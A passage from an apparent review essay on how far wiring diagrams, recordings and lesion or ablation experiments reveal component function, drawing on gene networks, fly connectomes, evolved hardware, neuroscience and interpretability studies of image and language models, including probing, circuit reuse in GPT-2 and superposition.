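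The first of these differs from the others in the signs of its connections, but the AND and OR versions have the same wiring and signs. They differ only in whether both regulators have to bind to the DNA before the cell reads the gene. Similarly, in the equation at the start of this section, a unit with two inputs of weight 1 is an AND gate if it switches on at a total of 1.5, and an OR gate if it switches on at 0.5.

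Ingram and colleagues found both matching and opposing signs among the bi-fans reported in yeast, but the OR gate was their own variation. They conclude that listing a network's motifs reveals little about function without measurements of how each motif behaves over time.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, argue that wiring does determine more general properties of a network's behavior. For all 104 possible three-component motifs, they measured the complexity of the dynamics and the variety of cycles each motif can settle into, rather than which pattern of gene activity it produces. This fits with the two-unit loop, whose wiring determined whether a lasting rhythm was possible but not whether one occurred. However, a biologist who wants to know what a particular bi-fan does in a yeast cell needs a more specific answer, of the kind Ingram and colleagues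 were looking for.

### A chip with connections missing from its diagram

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit whose diagram, unlike the earlier ones, leaves out some of the connections that matter. Thompson used a programmable chip made of small cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of these cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat.

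Thompson used a computer to evolve the circuit rather than designing it himself. The computer generated 50 random configurations, tried each on the physical chip, and bred new ones from the better performers, with occasional mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best configuration made no visible mistakes.

He then worked out which cells it needed. Tracing every path that could lead to the output ruled out about half the circuit. Separately, he held cells at a constant value and kept each one that way unless the performance got worse. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without harming performance, and some of these had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant might cause only a few stray pulses or a slight delay. But one cell's output was not connected to anything, and holding that cell constant still damaged the performance severely.

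Thompson suggests that these cells affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. With the wiring diagram unchanged, performance dropped by about 7% when he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, and warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies the circuit could tell apart.

This is an extreme case. Engineers normally avoid such effects by restricting how parts may interact, which is why a simulator can run the 6502 from its diagram. Evolution need not follow those restrictions, and it didn't in Thompson's experiment. Brains also contain influences that don't follow the wiring, such as modulators that spread through the tissue. Removing a component may reveal such an influence when tracing its connections would not, but removal alone doesn't show how the influence travels.

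### How much a connectome can predict

The strongest evidence for wiring diagrams comes from the fruit fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model from the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they estimated them by training the model to detect motion. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they hadn't trained it on neural recordings.

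This result shows that a connectome can narrow the possibilities a great deal. But Lappalainen and colleagues also specified what the circuit was for, so *ApproxBrain*'s description of models of this kind as predicting activity "from wiring alone" is an overstatement. In Cummins's terms, the researchers started with a capacity of the whole system and used the wiring to work out what the parts contribute to it. The approach is much less promising for a region whose overall task nobody knows. The researchers also found that it is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in real brains do.

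In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and a "student" network with the same synaptic weights but different neuron properties. The shared weights often did little to determine the student's activity. But when the researchers trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its activity came to match too. Their theory can also help identify which neurons to record. Both networks are artificial, and the student has exactly the right weights, which no real connectome provides. Even so, experimenters may not need to measure every neuron property the connectome leaves out if they can record a few well-chosen cells.

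Another approach is to use findings about neurons that have already been studied. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used a language model to propose functions for about 9,000 cell types in the fly brain. Tracing paths by hand helps little at this scale, because about 80% of the cell types connect to one another within five steps. For each cell type, Yin and Cardona gave the model its connections and published findings about other cells in the same pathways, but withheld any known function of the cell type itself.

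Yin and Cardona then checked 488 cell types whose functions were already known. The model's descriptions resembled the published descriptions of the same cell type more closely than those of other types. When they withheld the known functions and disguised the names of the other cell types, 77% of the similarity scores fell. Disguising all the names but keeping the known functions made much less difference. So the model relied heavily on what experiments had shown about the neighbours, and the wiring mostly helped it apply that information to the right cell type.

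Similarity between two pieces of text is a weak test, since a vague description of a visual neuron will resemble many others. A cell type called LoVPN, which other researchers described after the language model's release, provided a better test. They found that its response to light grew stronger after they removed the fly's antennae, which carry signals from other senses. This closely matches the language model's hypothesis that the cell responds to visual objects when input from competing senses is weak, but it is only one case.

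Even a working simulation of a connectome doesn't give a single answer about which neurons matter. In the walking simulator described earlier, *ApproxBrain* changed only the task and searched again for a small circuit that was sufficient for it. The best circuits found for the two tasks had 155 and 149 neurons, most of them input and motor neurons that the search had to keep. Of the 11 other neurons across the two circuits, only three appeared in both. With a looser tolerance, other circuits of about the same size as the published one also passed. These results are from the simulator and may not hold for a fly.

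### When researchers know every weight

Researchers know every term in the equation for a trained artificial network. They can calculate its output for any input, and there are no stray electrical effects to account for. They still want a shorter explanation of which components matter and what those components compute, but several explanations may pass the same tests.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given its assumptions, the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a fixed set of standards.

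To test whether current standards achieve this, they trained networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

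One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and measured how often its answers differed from those of the whole network:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs with the same answer}}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that its neurons could be computing and found about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

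One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activity above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 0.75. Both descriptions fit its activity perfectly, and which one suits the rest of the explanation depends on how we interpret the neurons that come after it.

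The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The test is a form of activation patching. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be on a different input, makes the corresponding change to the neurons that supposedly carry that value, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways of placing them in the network. A perfect score on an intervention test is much stronger evidence than a match in activity, but it still didn't show which algorithm the network was using.

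The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and many of the interpretations must be very similar. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it is sufficient, not that the intact network relies on it. But two different algorithms both passed in a network with six hidden neurons, which is a real conflict, and the problem got worse with size. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy.

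Nobody can repeat these counts on a language model, because exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

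Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. There was no clear further drop beyond four. Adding noise to the training inputs left fewer valid circuits but more interpretations overall.

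They also propose stricter standards. An explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, not just a convenient selection, and anyone who leaves out a component should have to show that it makes no difference. Wang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 Small when they knocked out more attention heads and exposed the weakness of a smaller circuit that had scored well. Another proposal is that an explanation should pass several different kinds of test, since a wrong one is less likely to pass them all.

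Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the network's answers on familiar inputs, so someone with only that aim doesn't need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to delete part of the network has to be more careful, because a neuron missing from one perfect circuit may be essential to another, and she can't tell from the circuits' scores which of them the intact network depends on.

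## What a component's activity shows about its role

Recording what a system's components do while it runs can help researchers choose between explanations that fit its output equally well. If a neuron fires whenever an animal sees a face, researchers might infer that it represents faces or helps to recognise them. AI researchers often reason the same way about artificial neurons.

A component is selective if it is more active for some inputs than for others, so that its tuning curve isn't flat. For inputs that fall into classes, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

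$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for beds and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

In decoding, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the activity of many components at once. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activity contains information about that property.

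A component described as selective for one category may also respond to others. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, point out that the term "face-selective" covers both a component that responds only to faces and one that responds to almost everything but slightly more to faces.

### How a recording can mislead

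A component's activity may reflect a computation that happens somewhere else. Suppose people press a button with their thumb whenever they see a face. The retina, upstream of the recognition, carries all the visual information they need to tell faces from houses. The thumb muscles, downstream, are almost perfectly selective for faces. We know from the anatomy that thumbs don't recognise faces, but in the middle of an unfamiliar network it is much easier to mistake a selective component for the one doing the recognition.

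A recording may not even show whether a component's activity came before or after the thing it matches. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied one network that classifies photographs and others that generate pictures, and found units in both kinds whose activity matches particular objects. A unit in the generator that is active wherever a lampshade appears is part of the computation that draws the lampshade. It can't be detecting the lampshade, because the picture doesn't exist yet.

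A component that seems to respond to one property may be responding to something that tends to accompany it, as with the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness in Space Invaders. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that "body-selective" units in image networks are highly sensitive to whether limbs are visible and may rely too much on cues such as bare skin.

The attention heads in *Geneformer*, a network trained on the gene activity of single cells, mostly reflect which genes are active together, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026). This can make the heads seem to track which genes regulate which, but two genes can be active together because a third controls both. Disabling the heads that best matched known regulation did not reduce the network's score for predicting the effects of disturbing a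 gene. But that score may not be sensitive enough to detect much, because it also stayed at exactly 0.704 when the researchers zeroed the neuron blocks of three whole layers.

Or the information may be there without anything reading it. Imagine a network that has to report how bright a lamp is. One hidden unit, *h*₁, carries the brightness. Two others, *h*₂ and *h*₃, are each 1 if the lamp is red and 0 if it is green, plus independent normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The output is

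$$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

A probe that adds *h*₂ and *h*₃ and classifies the input as "red" when the sum is above 1 will be right 99.8% of the time. Both units are also as selective as the index allows. But the probe applies its own weights to these units, while the network's weights on them are zero, so removing both would leave the network's output exactly the same.

### Do selective units matter more?

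Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on its most selective units. They used three image classifiers, ranging from a small network for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for photographs. They held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. (In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a set of neurons that look for the same pattern all over the picture.)

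In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their highly selective units may be misleading.

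Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hides the damage to individual ones. They removed units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. They confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but found that it predicted the largest loss in any single class quite well. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, which concerned accuracy averaged over all classes.

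If you search 365 classes for the one that loses the most accuracy, you will always find some loss. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the loss on other images. They tested how well a similar network could tell ski resorts from other places, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in one layer cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, although accuracy over all classes barely changed. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

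The four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which fit a ski resort. Bau and colleagues chose the units for the damage their removal caused and interpreted them afterwards. Their result therefore shows that the units a class depends on can be easy to interpret, but not that a unit chosen because it responds to snow will matter for ski resorts.

A different question is whether a network needs selective units at all. Removal can't answer it, because the network has already learned to work with the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, minimising

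$$\text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

so that a negative α discourages selectivity. In one network, accuracy rose by over 2% when they did this. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 at no cost, and almost to zero with a drop of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse.

So networks can do these tasks without selective units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, just as a lobster may need a synapse that another working circuit lacks. Selectivity may also have mattered earlier, during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Removing units from the finished network would not reveal this.

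Dipani and Ratan Murty applied a standard brain-scanning test for category-selective regions to 35 trained networks and found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs with those of the corresponding regions in people. The human responses were almost identical from one person to the next, with correlations of about 0.98 to 1.01 after a correction for noise, which can push the figure slightly above 1. Even the best network's correlations were 0.25 to 0.32 lower.

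They also used the networks' activity to predict the brain responses. Leaving out the selective units made little difference, and using only those units made the predictions much worse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the study as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. But this experiment tested whether the units help to predict brain responses, not whether the network needs them to recognise a face. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle tested recognition in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, and found that removing category-selective units caused selective deficits that differed between groups of units.

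Recent results from networks that process text or puzzles vary just as much. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network that fills in Sudoku-style grids, with neurons that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers held the neurons for one cell at their average activity. The probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell barely changed. This result is unusually clear because the second cell serves as a control on the same board.

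*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 (patterns of activity across many neurons) that responded strongly when a particular name was the indirect object. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on sentences with that name and had essentially no effect on other sentences. The effect was specific but partial, since Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on their own sentences.

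*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes words like "the" from words like "dog". Removing it barely changed the model's predictions. According to the paper, this is because training spreads the distinction over many units, so none of them is necessary.

The importance of one neuron may even be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 250,880 such neurons. The typical effect of removing one was about a quarter of the smallest effect that the researchers could distinguish from rounding error. When they scored importance separately on two halves of their data, the two rankings of single neurons were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.059, but for groups of 100 the correlation was 0.781. In a model like this, researchers can easily find what a neuron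 responds to, but they may have to remove a hundred neurons at a time to learn whether those responses matter.

### Readable information and used information

Probes raise the same problem. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained probes to read grammatical properties from its final layer, deleted the information that the probes had found, and checked whether BERT could still predict words. If a probe reads the activity *h* with weights *w*, the deletion is

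$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no probe could do better than guessing the most common answer.

The formula also shows why a readable property may not matter. If the next stage reads the same activity with weights *v*, the deletion changes its total by

$$-\frac{(w \cdot h)(v \cdot w)}{w \cdot w}$$

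This is zero whenever *v* · *w* is zero. In the lamp example *w* is (0, 1, 1) and *v* is (1, 0, 0), so deleting the colour changes nothing.

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. The probe identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

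In these tests, however, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries a little when it has to predict a hidden word, so the claim that it doesn't use them holds only for the easier task of predicting a visible one.

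A network can encode information that is no use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task, because it never varied. But a probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.9% it reached in a network trained on pairs with mixed tenses.

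Much of the information came from the ready-made lists of numbers that represented each word before training began. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on the full set of sentences, but started from random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson decoded the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system. Only some of that activity also predicted how people categorised the objects. Linking activity to behaviour is a better test of a region's role than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. Activity in a region that received a copy of the decision would predict people's answers very well without having helped to produce them.

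### What recordings are good for

Recording a component's activity can rule out some roles for it. If a neuron first responds to a face after the viewer's thumb has moved to press a button, that response did not cause the press. If one stage of a network carries no information about a variable, and no route bypasses that stage, later stages can't be using the variable.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a variable is missing, because most probes can only add up weighted activity and apply a threshold. If two units carry the two inputs to XOR, for example, such a probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even though later layers could compute the answer perfectly.

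Recordings also show where information becomes easy to read. An image classifier's later layers can put the information in the pixels into a more convenient form, but they can't add any information about the picture. In Bau and colleagues' classifier, the number of object types matched by at least one unit rose from 28 to 51 between the third-last and the last of the layers that scan the picture, while the number of matched object parts fell slightly, from 25 to 22. These layers are probably a good place to start studying how the network puts objects together.

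A recording can also suggest which experiment to do next, as the Name Mover Heads' attention to "Mary" suggested a test for copying. A unit the network can work without may still be a useful indicator. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* argues that such a unit's firing is good evidence that a feature the network relies on is active, even though many other units carry the same feature.

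## Components that serve several functions

Even when researchers know what a component responds to, they may not know how many processes use it. If several processes share a component, removing it makes all of them fail. Researchers who measure only one of those processes will see only that failure and will probably name the component after it.

Suppose an electronic till has a single adder and three tasks. It totals bills, counts the customers who come in, and works out when a parking ticket sold now will expire. Each task also needs a part of its own: a price list, a sensor on the door or a clock. An engineer removes one part at a time:

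| Part removed | Bills | Customer count | Parking tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | fail | fails | fail |
| Price list | fail | works | work |
| Door sensor | work | fails | work |
| Clock | work | works | fail |
| Power supply | fail | fails | fail |

If she tests only bills, the adder, the price list and the power supply look alike, and she might label all three "bill parts". A colleague who tests only parking tickets will call the adder a parking part. Testing all three tasks separates the adder from the price list, but not from the power supply. To separate the adder from the power supply, she needs a task that uses electricity but not addition, such as showing the time. She could also look at how the tasks fail, since the screen goes dark without power but shows wrong numbers if the adder is faulty.

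Saying that a part of a till is dedicated to bills implies that none of the till's other tasks depend on it, so tests on bills alone cannot establish the claim. An engineer at least has a full list of the till's tasks, but nobody has a full list of the tasks that a gene or brain region might contribute to.

### Genes with many effects

Geneticists often name a gene after the trait that led them to it, as they did with *HTT*, the gene behind Huntington's disease. But many genes influence several traits, which is called pleiotropy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, give the example of phenylketonuria. A fault in one gene disables an enzyme that turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine, which can lead to intellectual disability, eczema and unusual pigmentation. Like the adder, the enzyme has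 one role and many effects. It performs a single reaction, but the body needs tyrosine to make pigment, and the phenylalanine that builds up harms the brain.

Liu and colleagues measured how far such effects can spread. They studied 100 yeast genes that code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. They deleted the genes one at a time and measured 184 traits of the cells' size, shape and layout. Deleting *RFX1* changed 122 of the traits, and deleting *CRZ1* changed 46. Many of these traits overlap; for example, a bigger cell is usually also longer. When the researchers grouped related traits into clusters, the changes still fell into 23 clusters for *RFX1* and 16 for *CRZ1*.

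Repeating the deletions in a second strain of yeast, whose genome differs from the first by about 0.5%, reproduced only some of the effects. Of the 46 traits that changed in the first strain when *CRZ1* was deleted, 22 also changed in the second. The activity of other genes was even less consistent. When a typical transcription factor was deleted, only 15% of the genes whose activity changed in the first strain also changed in the second, though the exact share depends on how large a change has to be to count. Of the changes that recurred, 10.8% involved genes that the missing protein is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the others. Most effects of a deletion therefore seem to be specific to one strain, and repeating the deletion in another strain helps to separate them from the gene's regular function.

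Estimates of how many traits a typical gene affects vary widely. In a yeast study described in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, deleting a gene changed a median of 7 of 253 traits. According to the review, the strict threshold for counting a change probably hid some effects. In *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, 69% of 3,268 mouse knockouts differed from normal mice on more than one measurement, 19% on exactly one and 11% on none.

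Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, compared different kinds of data on human genes. In a database of inherited disorders, only 287 of 4,999 genes had effects in just one broad category. But in two collections of genome-wide association data, which link common genetic variants to traits across large populations, 60% and 41% of the genes were linked to only one cluster of related traits. This is likely because inherited disorders often involve a badly damaged gene and a doctor who lists every symptom, whereas common variants have small effects that are easy to miss. So a gene that seems to affect only one trait in one kind of data may show effects on many in another.

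### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that brain regions normally serve several functions. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, call his "massive redeployment" hypothesis possibly the most radical theory of neural reuse, the idea that the brain gives existing circuits new uses while keeping their old ones. Anderson reasons that brains use a lot of energy, and that reusing a circuit should take less energy than developing a new one. He therefore expects a typical region to support many functions across very different kinds of task. He also predicts that older regions will have acquired more uses, because they have been available for longer, and that recently evolved abilities will draw on more scattered regions.

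His evidence comes from comparing brain scans across tasks. The same regions are active in many different tasks, and language, which presumably evolved late, activates more widely scattered regions than perception or attention does. This fits his predictions, but as with other recordings, activity in a region doesn't show that the region is necessary for the task. A scan also averages over many neurons, so two tasks could activate the same region while using different cells within it.

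Studies of reading add another kind of evidence by following what happens as people acquire a skill. Ptak and colleagues describe work in which both halves of the brain responded about equally to faces in people who couldn't read. In people who could, the right half responded more strongly, and the more literate people were, the more reading had taken over face-sensitive areas on the left. Reading is too recent for a brain region to have evolved for it, so it must use tissue that could do something else.

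Anderson concludes that the brain isn't made of separable parts and that researchers should stop trying to divide it by looking for tasks that fail separately. Ptak and colleagues disagree, saying that the main achievement of lesion studies has been identifying the functional sub-components of abilities, and that specialised places matter much less. Many of these studies paid little attention to where the damage was. If a patient can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects, recognising faces must involve something that recognising objects doesn't require, whatever else the damaged tissue used to do.

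Under this reply, many conclusions about how abilities break down into parts still hold, but researchers can no longer infer a region's function from the effects of a lesion. Ptak and colleagues themselves propose that mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turning, grew out of circuits for planning movements. If they are right, a researcher who damaged such a circuit would find a "rotation area" if they tested only mental rotation, or a "movement area" if they tested only reaching.

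### Networks trained on many tasks

Few researchers have trained animals on many tasks because it takes so long, but it is much easier with artificial networks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 15 tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then has to respond in that direction, while in another it has to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies the task.

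The researchers looked for patterns of activity at which the network comes to rest under a given input. For the tasks that require remembering a direction, these resting patterns form a ring, and the network's position on the ring stores the direction. To find out whether two tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task input gradually from one to the other:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{task 1}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{task 2}}$$

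They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and tracked the resting patterns. For several memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly and never disappeared, so the tasks were sharing it. For two tasks with less in common, the relevant resting pattern jumped to a different place. A jump isn't conclusive, since a different route between the two inputs might have shown a smooth connection.

Driscoll and colleagues call these shared structures dynamical motifs. Unlike the wiring motifs in gene networks, they are patterns of activity. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so sharing wasn't just a way to save space. Some tasks, however, had their own motifs.

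When the researchers held one cluster of units at zero, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. During the delay, the ring lies at an angle where it doesn't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring normally turns so that it does, but without this cluster it no longer turned properly. Someone who had tested only one of these tasks could have named the cluster after it. Testing all 15 tasks and then examining the ring showed that the cluster supports an operation several tasks share.

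This worked partly because the units' activity couldn't be negative. In networks that allowed negative activity, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groups of tasks, but the shared structure didn't correspond to individual units. Removing units from such a network, one by one or in groups, could easily fail to reveal that structure.

### Attention heads that work on two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 is also used for other tasks. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on their second task, and first confirmed that the larger model has a similar circuit. The second task describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. It always answered with one of the three colours,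 but was right only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching showed that the indirect object task and the colour task both start with heads that detect a repeated word, such as "pencil" in the colour task, and end with mover heads that copy a word into the answer. Between these steps, the indirect object task uses inhibition heads to rule out the wrong name. The colour task instead uses "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last position and so help the mover heads find the right colour. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

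Merullo and colleagues compared the 2% of heads with the largest effects in each task. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head mattered only for the indirect object task, and three content gatherers only for the colour task. A different cut-off would give a different percentage, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

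The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Patching them slightly improved the model's performance. Judged on this task alone, they would look like a minor source of interference, although they are essential to the other task.

The researchers then tested whether these heads could do the same job in the colour task by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, but the intervention relied on the researchers knowing which answers were wrong. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as we would expect from a head that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. Better evidence is that the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours after the inhibition heads were changed, as the inhibition heads'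 role in the indirect object task predicts. So the heads could perform the same role in a task where the model wasn't using them well.

Not every pair of tasks shares components like this. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to compare numbers has almost nothing in common with its indirect object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assume that components are or aren't reused in a new setting. It also warns that two tasks may share components only because their answers take the same form, such as yes or no. That could explain some of the overlap described above, because both of those tasks end by copying a word from the prompt.

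We may also learn little about any particular task by removing a component that every task depends on. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict brain activity in people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Setting to zero a small set of weights that mattered for all three languages lowered the accuracy of the predictions (measured as a correlation) by 60%. Removing weights that mattered mostly for one language mainly affected predictions for its speakers. But losing the shared weights also severely damaged the model's ability to predict text, so this test shows that they are necessary but can't show what they do.

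### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The till's adder does the same thing for every task, but many neurons in language models respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, and the dimensions are the independent values available to store features, at most one per neuron.

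Suppose two neurons have to store how much a text is about rugby, chess and chemistry, with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network uses three directions 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The activity of the two neurons is *h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃. A later stage reads a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two different directions is −½, so the reading for rugby is

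$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

and the other two work the same way. For a text purely about rugby, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and turning negative numbers into zero gives exactly the right answer. For a text about rugby and chess they are ½, ½ and −1, so both subjects seem half as strong as they are. If all three subjects are present, every reading is zero, just as if none were.

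This interference does little harm when features are rare. If each of three subjects appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.03% of texts. If each appeared in half of all texts, the interference would occur in half of them.

The first neuron becomes more active for rugby and less active for chess and chemistry, while the second responds in opposite directions to chess and chemistry and does not respond to rugby. Holding the first neuron at zero reduces the rugby reading to 0 and lowers the readings for chess and chemistry from 1 to 0.75. Holding the second at zero leaves the rugby reading unchanged, but a text about either chess or chemistry then gives a reading of 0.25 for both. To a researcher who tested only rugby, the first neuron would look like a "rugby neuron" and the second would appear to do nothing.

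A neuron can also respond to several things when there is no shortage of dimensions. Two neurons could store two features along diagonal directions without interference, and both neurons would still respond to both features. A mixed response is therefore only weak evidence of superposition. Neurons in the brain also have mixed responses. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Rigotti and colleagues could decode details of the task from a population of neurons even after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those details.

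### Choosing new units

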